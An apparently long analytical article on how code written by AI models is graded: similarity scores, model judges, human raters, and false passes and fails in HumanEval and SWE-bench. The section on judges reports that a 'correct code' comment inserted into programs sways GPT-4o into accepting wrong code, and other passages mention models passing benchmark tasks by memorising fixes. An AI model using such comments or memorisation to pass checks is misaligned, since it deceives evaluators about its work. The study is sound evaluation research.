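
| Model | Passed the tests | BLEU | CodeBERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.2% | 0.301 | 0.862 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.6% | 0.246 | 0.844 |
| CodeQwen1.5 7B | 61.9% | 0.317 | 0.857 |
| WizardCoder 13B | 1.2% | 0.036 | 0.752 |

BLEU puts CodeQwen, a small open model, ahead of both GPT models, and CodeBERTScore gives 0.752 to a model that solved almost nothing.

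Naik also found that CodeBERTScore correlates strongly (0.72) with editing effort, and suggested using it to measure that instead. But Naik estimated the effort without having programmers edit anything, using the number of single-character changes needed to turn the answer into the reference, relative to the length of the longer text. The correlation is therefore mostly between two kinds of text similarity. By this measure, Function C above needs a lot of editing, although it actually needs none.

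*CONCUR* (2026) found a similar pattern with newer models. It asked 23 models to write 115 Java programs that do several things at once. A tool called Java PathFinder then ran each program through many possible orderings of its parallel steps, looking for errors such as deadlocks. GPT-5 passed 89 tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 78, but their average CodeBLEU scores were almost identical, at 0.576 and 0.579. Zephyr 7B passed only 4 tasks but averaged 0.531, higher than Llama 3.3, which passed 57 and averaged 0.514.

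Across all 23 models, pass rate and average CodeBLEU still correlate at roughly 0.7. Averaging over many answers removes much of the noise, so CodeBLEU can usually distinguish a good model from a terrible one, but it is a poor way to grade a single answer or compare two models of similar ability. Researchers who still report it tend to give it a minor role. *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* (2026), for example, uses pass@k as its main measure and CodeBLEU as a supplement.

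Another approach is to train a model to predict test results. *CodeScore* (Dong and colleagues) looks at a program without running it and estimates the share of tests it would pass. Its estimates correlated with the real results much better than the older scores did. *MATCH* (2025) learned in a similar way from HumanEval's pass and fail labels. Researchers still have to run many programs to get the training data (Dong and colleagues prepared more than 100 tests per task, on average), and the model may learn any errors in the test results.

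### Asking a model to read the code

Early model judges were poor at telling whether code was correct. *CodeJudge-Eval* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2024) showed models 1,860 programs and asked whether each was correct, failed to compile or had some other error. GPT-4o was right 84.3% of the time, but always answering "some other error" would have been right 81.2% of the time. The models also misjudged programs for problems they could solve themselves.

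*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 judges on an easier task. Each judge saw a problem with one right and one wrong answer and had to pick the right one, so guessing would score 50%. The 5,352 pairs of answers covered writing code, repairing code and writing tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 59%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons at length before answering, averaged 82%. Gemini scored only 62% on the hardest code-writing pairs, partly because Jiang and colleagues rated a pair as harder when fewer of the best judges got it right.

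Judges do better when they have more information. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 predicted whether patches for SWE-bench Verified would pass, without running any code, and was right 93.0% of the time. It could explore the whole project and read both the gold patch and the tests. Some of its errors came from assuming what a function did instead of tracing it. This method could save a lot of computing, but tests are still necessary because the judge needed to read them.

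Judges also react to things that make no difference to what the code does, which is a bigger problem than their average accuracy. Python ignores comments, so adding one can't change the result of a test. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) put the comment "correct code" at the top of Python programs. GPT-4o then accepted 92% of the correct programs, up from 85%, but caught only 51% of the wrong ones, down from 63%. Comments that misdescribed the task had the opposite effect. In Java, they cut the share of correct programs that GPT-4o accepted from 86.5% to 59.8%. A false comment is a real flaw, but not the kind the judge was looking for. Asking the judge to write test cases before scoring did not fix the problem.

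Changing the order of the two programs in a pair also changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14% in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. Grading each program separately avoids this problem, but ten open models that did so on a scale of 1 to 5 gave both programs in a pair the same score about half the time.

*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) added a note about the code to the judge's instructions without changing the code itself. When the note described the first program as a refined revision of the other, a small open model, Qwen3-4B, favoured it. The model's accuracy rose from 67.5% to 76.7% when the first program was correct, and fell from 75.4% to 65.5% when it was wrong. A larger GPT judge's accuracy at picking the correct test fell from 77.5% to 62.5% when a note described that test as having rich formatting and trivia.

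Asking a model to review code more carefully can backfire. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models correct and buggy versions of more than 700 small programs. The models often rejected correct code, and they did so more often when the prompt also asked them to explain the fault and fix it. Such a prompt probably encourages the model to find a fault. Jin and Chen propose running both the original program and the model's "fixed" version against tests, so their remedy still relies on executing code.

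Most of these judges are now a year or more behind the best models, so the accuracy figures probably understate what a current judge can do. It is less clear whether the biases have shrunk as much as accuracy has improved. Anyone using a judge can easily check for these biases by swapping the order of the answers and removing the code comments to see whether the verdict changes.

### Asking people

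The student graders in the study by Messer and colleagues agreed poorly about correctness and even less about elegance, readability and documentation, where the average alpha was below 0.1. Tests rarely measure these last three qualities, so a benchmark that includes them has to rely on some kind of reader, and a shared rubric alone won't make the readers consistent.

People can agree much better when they label patches for correctness than when they choose letter grades. *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018) reports an alpha of 0.734 among people who labelled patches, which is above the usual minimum. This may be largely because whether a patch fixes a bug is a narrower question, which leaves less room for taste.

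Coding agents often produce whole applications, which people grade on several criteria. *Trace2Eval* (2026) had two people score each piece of work, and a third person then used both sets of scores, the reasons for them and the work itself to set the final grades. A judge agent did better than the human average on some criteria, such as how rich the features were, but *Trace2Eval* still recommends human review for judgements that depend on context.

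High agreement between two programmers shows that a label is repeatable, but the label can still be wrong because both may have overlooked the same bug.

### The tests mark their own work

Most of the comparisons above share a weakness. Naik, Jiang and colleagues, and *Agentic Code Reasoning* all treat the test verdict as the truth and count how often another method matches it. If the tests accept a wrong program and a judge spots the bug, the judge's correct verdict is counted as an error.

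If 5% of a benchmark's test verdicts are wrong, a reader who never made a mistake would agree with only 95% of them, while the tests would score 100% by definition. These studies measure how well reading predicts the result of running the code, so they can't show that the tests are right or that a judge with 93% agreement is less accurate than the tests.

Some of the evidence doesn't depend on this assumption. Anyone can see that function B returns the smallest number, whatever the results of a benchmark's tests. The bugs in Jin and Chen's programs were known in advance, so a judge that rejects the corrected version is wrong, however good the tests are. *CONCUR* reports a manual check in which two researchers inspected 115 of the 829 programs its tool had accepted and confirmed 106 (92%) as correct. This gives some reassurance about false passes, but it doesn't measure false fails because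 the researchers did not inspect the rejected programs in the same way.

Labels can be less reliable when nobody has checked them by running the code. *Delulu* (2026) started with about 40,000 pairs of code completions. A language model had deliberately written one completion in each pair to be faulty. Judges from the GPT-5 family got both completions in a pair right between 52% and 90% of the time, depending on the type of error. But some of the "faulty" completions may have been valid code, and *Delulu* warns against drawing strong conclusions from these early numbers. Its final version kept only pairs that had been run in Docker and reviewed by human experts.

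The case for running code rather than comparing text is strong. Whether running code is also better than asking a good reader depends on how good the tests are. Where decent tests exist, running them seems the better default, because comments and confident claims in an answer can't affect the result. A good reader is still useful as a second opinion. If the reader's verdict differs from the test result, one of them is wrong, and a person should check which.

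### When there is nothing to run

Sometimes running the code is impractical. Alizadeh, Saurabh and Castor (2026), in *Green AI*, measured the energy that 25 open models use to complete code. For McEval, a benchmark of small self-contained programs, they ran the completed code against tests. For RepoBench, where the model has to write the next line of a file in a larger project, they compared the model's line with the original. Running the code would have meant installing each project's dependencies and building all of its software, which would have limited the size of the study.

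There are reasonable arguments for scoring a model's predicted line of code by comparing it with the developer's original. The model sees much of the surrounding project, so it can be expected to use the project's own names, and a single line leaves less room for variation than a whole program. A nearly correct line can also save a developer some typing. But a line that differs from the original by one character may still break the program, so these scores measure resemblance to what the developer wrote rather than correctness.

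Developers are often in a similar position when they have several candidate patches and no test that covers the bug. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) notes that methods that don't run the code have less overhead but can be less reliable and may respond to style. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) tested such a method by having a Gemini model choose among three patches from different models for each SWE-bench Verified task, without access to the hidden tests. A random choice would have solved 76.1% of the tasks, and a perfect one 84.4%. The Gemini model's choices solved 78.2%, about a quarter of the possible gain over random choice. Always taking the patch from the best of the three models, Claude Opus 4.5, would have solved 76.8%.

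## How often do wrong programs pass?

A false pass is a wrong program that the tests accept. Researchers estimate how common false passes are by writing more tests for a benchmark and retesting the answers that passed the original ones. On HumanEval and SWE-bench Verified, the new tests have rejected from 1% to 23% of those answers. Much of that spread comes from differences in how thorough the new tests were.

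### Why no number of tests is enough

This function is supposed to return the second-largest distinct value in a list, or `None` if there isn't one:

```python
def second_largest(xs):
    best = second = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best, second = x, best
        elif x > second:
            second = x
    return second

assert second_largest([3, 1, 2]) == 2
assert second_largest([5, 9, 7, 1]) == 7
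assert second_largest([10, 20]) == 10
```

It passes all three tests. It also gets these inputs wrong:

```python
second_largest([])            # returns 0, should be None
second_largest([4, 4, 1])     # returns 4, should be 1
second_largest([-5, -2, -9])  # returns 0, should be -5
```

The function has two bugs. It starts from 0, so it fails whenever the right answer is negative or `None`. It also treats a second copy of the largest value as the runner-up.

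A few more tests would catch both bugs, but no finite set of tests catches every possible bug. For any set of tests, a program could store the expected answers and return wrong answers for every other input. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Trying every input is practical only when there are few. A function of two 64-bit whole numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and a machine that tried a billion per second would need about 10^22 years. `second_largest` takes a list of any length, so it has infinitely many possible inputs.

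Tests can still give statistical evidence. If the test inputs are a random sample of those users will supply, a program that is wrong on a share p of user inputs has a (1 − p)^n chance of passing n tests. A program that fails on 5% of inputs has a 60% chance of passing ten tests, while one that fails on 0.5% has about a 2% chance of passing 764. But benchmark tests are rarely a random sample of real use, and a very rare input may be the most important one to get right.

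Adding test inputs also raises the oracle problem again, because each input needs a known correct output. Benchmarks usually have a reference solution that can produce it, but a developer who has just asked a model for new code usually doesn't.

### HumanEval with eighty times as many tests

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, introduced EvalPlus and used it to re-score answers to HumanEval tasks. For each task, ChatGPT generated about 30 test inputs from the reference solution. A program then altered these inputs according to their type. It changed a number by 1, removed or repeated a list item, or cut out part of a string, and it could alter the results again. Where a task allowed only certain inputs, such as positive numbers, a check filtered out the rest. EvalPlus then ran the reference solution and the model's answer on every remaining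 input and compared their outputs.

Small changes of this kind are good for finding bugs like those in `second_largest`. Repeating the 9 in `[5, 9, 7, 1]` gives `[5, 9, 9, 7, 1]`, and the function then returns 9 instead of 7.

The average number of tests per task rose from 9.6 to 764, and almost all of the 26 models scored lower. GPT-4 dropped from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about one in seven of its answers that passed the original tests was wrong. For one of the weaker models, the share was nearly one in four. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests but beat it on the expanded set. All of these models are now old, but the experiment showed that a respected benchmark could accept many wrong programs.

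One of the wrong answers was a ChatGPT function meant to return the items two lists share, in sorted order. It sorted the items and then converted them to a Python set, which doesn't keep order. The original tests used small numbers that happened to come out in order. When the shared items are 1, 6 and 8, the function returns `[8, 1, 6]`.

Liu and colleagues also found mistakes in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. The reference for checking dates rejected the 31st of every month because it lacked a pair of brackets, and none of the original tests exposed the error. Liu and colleagues rewrote the references, but *From Candidate Admission to Task-Level Return* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) reports that one still fails 7 of the 788 inputs that EvalPlus added for its task. That reference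 should find where a polynomial equals zero, and at one of its answers the polynomial is about −143.

### Coverage and deliberate bugs

Running more inputs helps only if some of them trigger the mistake, so test writers need a way to judge a suite. The most common measure is coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute. Low coverage is a clear warning, because a test can't find a bug in a line it never runs. High coverage is much weaker evidence that a suite will catch mistakes. The three tests for `second_largest` execute every line and take each branch both ways, yet miss both bugs.

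Mutation testing measures something closer to what a grader needs. It makes small deliberate changes to a correct program, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, and checks whether the tests reject each altered copy, called a mutant. Here is a correct solution to the same task:

```python
def second_largest(xs):
    values = sorted(set(xs))
    return values[-2] if len(values) > 1 else None
```

The call to `set` removes duplicates. A mutant without it passes all three tests above because none of them uses a list in which the largest value occurs twice. Adding `[4, 4, 1]` fixes this. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, though, so a surviving mutant doesn't always mean that a test is missing.

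The full set of EvalPlus tests is slow to run, so Liu and colleagues tried adding only a few of the new tests to each task, chosen in different ways. GPT-4 scored 88.4% on the original suite and 76.2% on the full set. It scored 86.0% with tests chosen to preserve the full set's branch coverage, 82.9% with tests chosen to catch the same mutants, and 78.7% with tests chosen to catch the same wrong answers from other models. The tests chosen using other models' wrong answers caught more of GPT-4's mistakes than the other two selections, and those chosen for coverage caught the fewest.

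### Re-marking patches to real software

The developers who wrote SWE-bench's tests were checking their own fixes and had no reason to anticipate the different fixes a model might try.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, rechecked 877 accepted patches from three coding tools on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed as part of the fix. Wang and colleagues first ran all of each project's existing tests, and found that 7.8% of the accepted patches broke something that worked under the developers' own fix. Counting these patches as failures lowered the tools' scores by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

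They then built PatchDiff, which gives a language model the gold patch and the tool's patch and prompts it to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. It found such a test for 29.6% of the accepted patches. A patch can behave differently from the gold patch and still be correct, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be right. They couldn't tell for the other 51, because the issue didn't specify the detail on which the two patches differed.

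From this sample, they estimated that about 11% of all accepted patches were wrong and that the three tools' scores were about 6 points too high. The estimate counts none of the 51 unsettled patches as wrong. If all of them were wrong, the share would be about 31%. That is very unlikely, but the gap between the two figures shows how much of the uncertainty comes from vague issues rather than from a lack of tests.

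One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a Python library for algebra. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating an ordinary point gave an error that its coordinates were imaginary. The patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. This fixed the error for ordinary points but also allowed points with imaginary coordinates, which SymPy is supposed to reject.

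In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests for SWE-bench Verified and for SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. Two of the researchers reviewed each case where a model's patch and the gold patch gave different results on a new test. They found weak tests in 26 Verified tasks and 23 Lite tasks. In one task, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data. The original test had gaps in both the x and y values, so a patch passed even though it crashed when only x had a gap.

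Some of the errors came from the harness. Its code for reading test logs sometimes mistook a comment for a test's name and so misrecorded which tests had passed. Repairing it exposed 79 wrong patches on Verified and 64 on Lite. In total, Yu and colleagues found 345 wrong patches that SWE-bench had accepted. Scores changed only modestly, with the leading agent on Verified falling from 55.0% to 53.6%, level with the agent that had been second. The team also reports that 15.7% of accepted patches on Verified and 28.4% on Lite failed the new tests, but those rates cover only the tasks in which it had found weak tests, not the whole benchmark.

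*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), whose first author also led the *UTBoost* work, reported a much harsher result after retesting 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 best agents on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 first wrote tests for the code that each fix affects, including lines that no test had reached. It then wrote incorrect variants of the gold patch that passed the original tests, and added tests to catch them. The new suites rejected 2,184 patches, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

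The *UTBoost* tests reject only 105 (1%) of the same 11,041 patches. Because the patches are the same, the difference comes entirely from the tests. A low rejection rate is therefore weak evidence that few wrong patches remain.

A high rate may partly reflect flaws in the new tests. Yu and colleagues found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the gold patch. They corrected these tests before reporting the 19.8%. Leaving those tasks out gives 15.2%, which is the safer figure. Some of the remaining rejections are for fairly minor faults. In one task for Django, a framework for building websites, 25 patches failed because they didn't convert a database password to text. The patches work unless the password was entered as a number.

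The SWE-ABS experiment also measured how much coverage and mutants each contributed. GPT-5's first attempt at extra tests lowered the agents' scores by an average of 10.3 points. Tests aimed at unexecuted lines increased the drop to 11.3 points, and tests aimed at mutants increased it to 14.6. On a sample from the harder SWE-bench Pro, scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, so a benchmark that is difficult for models can still have weak tests.

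Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, also used altered gold patches, and found that in 77% of SWE-bench Verified tasks at least one altered version passed every original test. This figure measures how common gaps in the tests are, not how often real agents' wrong patches pass because of them. The researchers wrote new tests for 211 tasks to close these gaps, and these tests lowered the scores of the ten best agents by 4.2% to 9.0%. Each new test had to pass with the gold patch, fail with at least one altered version, and still pass when the gold patch was rewritten without changing its behaviour. The last requirement guards against tests that reject correct alternatives.

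One of their examples shows why testing only the changed function may not be enough. Django has a function called `escape` that replaces special characters with codes so they are safe to put on a web page. A second function, `urlize`, reverses those codes before turning web addresses into links. An issue asked for a change to the codes. The agent Trae changed `escape` but not `urlize`, which still expected the old codes. The developers' tests checked only `escape`, so the patch passed.

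### Testing a whole program

When the task is to copy an existing program, the oracle problem almost disappears. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a working program that it can run but not read, along with the documentation. The agent has to write new source code, in any programming language, for a program that behaves the same way. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg.

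A second agent makes the tests by running the original program on many inputs and recording what it does. The expected outputs are therefore correct by definition, and the suites can be large, with a median of 770 tests per task. Every test must pass on the original program and fail on an obviously wrong dummy program.

The dummy catches tests that check almost nothing, such as whether the program exits without an error. Before Yang and colleagues screened for weak checks, an average of 18.5% of a task's tests passed on the dummy. Screening and rewriting reduced this to 3.7%, and they deleted the tests that still passed. In a sample of 100 projects, the finished suites executed an average of 79.7% of the lines of code, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests. However, many of the developers' tests check single functions. In the twelve projects where the developers had suites for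 the whole program, those suites executed slightly more of the code than the finished suites did, 66% compared with 62%.

Rejecting a dummy shows that a test can fail, but not that it would catch a program that is nearly right. Requiring a suite to catch well-chosen mutants would test for that. Yang and colleagues accept that a program could pass every test and still differ from the original on inputs nobody tried. This hardly mattered for their first results, because none of the nine models they tried passed all the tests for any task, but it will matter more as models improve. *ProgramBench Vetted* describes the company Vetto's own 50-task version, which also removes duplicate tests because repeated checks of the same behaviour give that behaviour extra weight in a partial score.

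### When a model writes the tests

Most of the studies above used a language model to write tests, but they had a correct program to supply or confirm the expected outputs. Without one, the model has to choose an input that exposes errors and also work out the correct output.

Models tend to choose ordinary inputs when they write tests. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,320 tests that four models, including GPT-5.4, had written for complex Java functions. About a fifth of the tests didn't compile or run successfully. Those that ran covered empty inputs in only 38.8% of the cases where they were relevant, missing values (`null`) in 34.8% and negative numbers in 23.8%. They also rarely checked the code that handles errors. A suite with these gaps could easily accept the faulty `second_largest`, which fails on an empty list and on negative numbers. People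 who write tests have long had the same bias towards inputs that work.

In *Correct Tests Are Not Enough*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) measured separately how well a model finds inputs that expose bugs and how well it predicts the correct outputs for those inputs. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, descriptions of 142 programming problems and asked for five tests for each. They also had a collection of wrong programs for every problem. With correct expected outputs, the model's inputs would have exposed 24.1% of these programs on average. Counting only the tests whose expected output the model got right, the figure was 12.2%, so errors in the expected outputs removed about half of the benefit. Liang and colleagues call the step from a revealing input to a working test "oracle conversion".

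Training the model to write correct tests, without rewarding it for catching bugs, raised the share of correct tests from 28.6% to 47.0%. But the model moved towards inputs with easier answers, and the share of wrong programs those inputs could expose fell to 21.6%. A reward that also counted bugs avoided this, though it raised the share of wrong programs actually caught only to 14.2%. A larger model would presumably do much better on all these measures, but the same trade-off could still arise wherever the inputs that reveal the most bugs are also the hardest to answer.

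Coding tools and companies that make training data often let the model write both the program and its tests. If the model misunderstands the task, the same misunderstanding can end up in both. Usami and colleagues tested this arrangement on two sets of 32 HumanEval tasks, with two models and four attempts per task. Each attempt had to include the code and at least three tests, and the researchers accepted it if the code passed its own tests and a few checks of form. They then ran the EvalPlus suite on every attempt they could evaluate.

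For each model and set of tasks, this rule accepted 80 to 107 of the 128 attempts. Of those, 4 to 9 failed the EvalPlus suite, a false-pass rate of 5% to 8%, although a few of the failures came from debatable points, such as whether 3.0 counts as a whole number. The rule also rejected 14 to 43 programs that passed the suite. Many of these had tests that tried to import the code from a file that didn't exist. When the researchers supplied the missing file name, the number rejected fell to 14 to 23.

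Other programs failed because their tests were wrong. One task was to add up the character codes of the capital letters in a string. For "woArBld", a test expected 213, which includes the code for a capital R that isn't in the string. The right answer is 131. Two other sets of tests each required the same call to return two different answers, which no normal function could do.

Such tests can still help in deciding when to trust a model. *Towards Functional Correctness of Large Code Models with Selective Generation* (Jeong, Kim and Park, 2026) uses generated tests to decide when a model should decline to answer, with the aim of limiting the share of wrong programs among the answers it gives.

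### Proof instead of tests

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs. To use one as an oracle, somebody first writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. For `second_largest`, the specification could have two parts. If the function returns a number, that number must be in the list and exactly one distinct value in the list must be larger. If it returns `None`, the list must have fewer than two distinct values. The model then writes the program and a proof that the program meets the specification for every possible list.

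A proof checker, such as the one in the programming language Lean, confirms that each step of the proof follows from fixed logical rules, regardless of who wrote the proof or how plausible it looks. If the checker is sound and the proof has no gaps or unapproved assumptions, the program meets the specification on all inputs. The faulty `second_largest` could never pass, because it doesn't meet this specification. Other systems, such as Dafny, search for most of the proof automatically, and the programmer adds hints where the search fails.

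Failing to prove a program correct is weaker evidence against it than failing a good test, which shows that the program returns the wrong output for a valid input. A correct program may be hard to prove. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they would ideally have verified models' answers formally, but they added tests instead because a verifier for arbitrary problems was out of reach.

DafnyBench, a 2024 benchmark for verified code, tests whether models can add the hints that Dafny needs to verify existing programs. VERINA, from 2025, tests whether models can write Lean code, specifications and proofs, and scores the three separately and together. Scoring the specifications separately makes sense because the checker does not check whether they are right.

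Suppose the specification for `second_largest` required only that the result be in the list and that some other value be larger. A correct program satisfies this, but so does one that always returns the smallest value. For `[5, 9, 7, 1]` that program returns 1 instead of 7, yet the checker would accept a valid proof that the program meets the specification. A single ordinary test would expose the mistake, so tests are worth running even on a program with a proof.

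Using a reference solution as the specification doesn't avoid the problem, because the reference can be wrong. HumanEval's original date checker wrongly rejected 31 December, so a program proven to agree with it on every input would reject that date too.

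## How often are correct programs failed?

Tests can also reject a program that does everything the task asked for. This is called a false fail, and it is harder to demonstrate than a false pass, which can be exposed by a single input that produces a wrong output. To confirm a false fail, somebody has to work out what the task required and decide whether the program or the test is at fault. Audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro suggest that between a sixth and a third of their tasks have serious faults, most of which can fail correct answers. The share of correct answers that actually fail is less clear, but on Verified it may be around one in ten.

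### Tests that ask for too much

Some tests demand a detail that the task never states. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the example of a Verified task called pylint-4551. Pylint checks Python code, and it comes with a tool, pyreverse, that draws diagrams of a program's classes. The issue complains that pyreverse ignores type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable should hold, and asks for them to appear in the diagrams. The developers' fix happened to include a new helper function called `get_annotation`, and their test file imports it by name:

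```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

Without that function, the import fails and none of the tests in the file run, even if the model's diagrams show the type hints correctly. Jimenez and colleagues tried to filter out tasks like this when they built SWE-bench, but they missed this one.

Other tests check behaviour that the task doesn't ask for. SymPy's `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for whole numbers x such that x^n and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The issue in the task sympy-18199 is that the function misses x = 0 when a is a multiple of p, so `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` leaves out a valid answer. The developers' pull request fixed this and two other issues, and also made the function work when p isn't prime. The task describes only the missing zero, but the tests cover all three issues. In OpenAI's runs, models often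 fixed the zero correctly and then failed the tests for the rest.

A test can fairly check some details that the description leaves out, because a good developer infers a lot from the surrounding code. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) count a test as fair if it would pass every correct fix that a competent developer could reasonably write from the description. A test that expects a standard type of exception is fair by this rule. They count one Django test as unfair. It checks the fix for a date field that crashed when someone submitted an enormous year, and it requires the repaired code to return exactly "0-0-0". A developer could just as reasonably return the submitted values unchanged, as the field already does for other invalid dates, but that fix would fail the test.

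### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 largely to remove tasks that fail correct programs. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026 it published an audit of the 138 of these that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

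The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too strict about how the fix was written. In 18.8%, the tests checked functionality that the description didn't mention. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

OpenAI selected tasks that o3 often failed, and a faulty test is one reason for failing, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. That is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500. The true number could be higher, as the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks. But o3 solved those consistently, so their tests can't be rejecting most correct answers.

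Even 16% mattered a great deal by then, because a model that solved every sound task and none of the 82 faulty ones would have scored 83.6%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Models did pass some of the faulty tasks, apparently in part because they had memorised details of the original fixes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

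In July 2026 OpenAI published a similar audit of SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Two separate reviews then examined the flagged tasks. In one, investigator agents checked each task several times, running tests and searching the project's code, partly to see whether nearby code settled an apparent ambiguity. A researcher then made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarised the two results as about 30%.

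It sorted the faults into four main categories:

- Overly strict tests enforce details of the implementation that the prompt doesn't specify.
- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that a model can't reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete fixes can pass.
- Misleading prompts point the model towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

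The 30% includes tasks with low coverage, which lets incorrect programs pass. The engineers chose low coverage as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, against 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Excluding those tasks, both reviews leave roughly a quarter of the benchmark with a fault that can fail a correct program. The two reviews overlapped on 74% of the categories that the agents had flagged, so their findings still differed a fair amount on what was wrong with a given task.

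Models can still pass some broken tasks. Leading models' scores on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, through weak tests, good guesses or memorization. OpenAI nevertheless withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark five months after making it.

Scale AI, which maintains SWE-bench Pro, has since revised it with Reflection AI. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that they repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. That is 66%, about twice OpenAI's estimate, but they counted more kinds of fault. In 247 of the 480 tasks, the main problem was in the harness or the environment. For example, the harness sometimes ran the tests for a whole project and used up the machine's memory. In 141 tasks the tests required something that the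 instruction never stated, and in another 15 the tests contradicted the instruction. These 156 tasks make up 21% of the benchmark, fairly close to the quarter implied by OpenAI's reviews.

One repaired task shows that the fault was in the instruction rather than the models. The task asks for a scanner that lists the applications installed on a Mac. If the scanner can't read an application's name, the test requires it to use the name of the application's folder without the ending `.app`. The original instruction didn't mention removing the ending, so some agents reported `Sample.app` instead of `Sample`. No system that Dan and colleagues tried had solved the task. After they added the missing rule to the instruction, all five systems solved it.

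### From faulty tasks to rejected answers

We can't use a count of faulty tasks to work out how many correct answers fail, because an unfair test may reject only an unusual design or nearly every solution except the original. Aggarwal and Hu tried to measure the effect of unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified by loosening tests and re-marking old answers.

Two model judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, first read each task's description and tests. A task was flagged only if both concluded that its tests would reject some reasonable fix. On tasks with known answers, this method caught 89% of those whose tests human audits had found too strict and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 in SWE-bench Pro (35%). The 30 best agents on Verified solved an average of 31% of its flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

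The flagged tasks might simply be harder, so a gap that size doesn't prove that the tests are unfair. Claude Opus 5.5 therefore rewrote the flagged tests to drop the requirements that the issue left open. Each new version still had to fail on the unrepaired project and pass with the gold patch and with patches that had passed before. Aggarwal and Hu then reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the requested change, and 1,331 (61%) passed the looser tests.

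Some of those 1,331 are probably wrong, since a looser test also passes more incorrect patches. To see how much this matters, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen the tests for 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the patches that had failed then passed. Most of these came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches that the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test rightly checked.

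Aggarwal and Hu therefore treat their results as upper bounds. If all 1,331 patches are correct, each of the 30 agents should gain 33 to 60 tasks, or about 9 percentage points on average. The agents scored about 75% on average, so the tests would have failed roughly one correct patch in ten.

This is smaller than the effect of false passes that Yu, Cao and colleagues found with the SWE-ABS tests, which cut the scores of a similar group of agents by 14.6 points on average. Their figure is probably too high as well. But it seems quite likely that Verified's tests wrongly accept at least as many patches as they wrongly reject, and that the two errors partly cancel in the final score.

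### A third of the verdicts in dispute

The most widely quoted error rates for SWE-bench Pro come from the start-up Datacurve. In May 2026 it drew 30 tasks at random from the benchmark and had ten model configurations attempt each one three times, for about 900 trials. A model judge then decided independently whether each patch solved the problem. VentureBeat reported that the benchmark's tests passed wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and "rejected correct implementations 24% of the time."

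Both figures must be shares of all trials, because they add up to about 32%, the share of all trials on which the judge and the tests disagreed. If instead 8.5% of wrong patches had passed and 24% of correct ones had failed, the overall disagreement rate would lie between 8.5% and 24%.

The distinction makes the result look considerably worse. Suppose the tests passed half of the trials. The table then has to look like this:

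| | Judge says correct | Judge says wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | 41.5% | 8.5% | 50% |
| Tests fail | 24% | 26% | 50% |
| Total | 65.5% | 34.5% | 100% |

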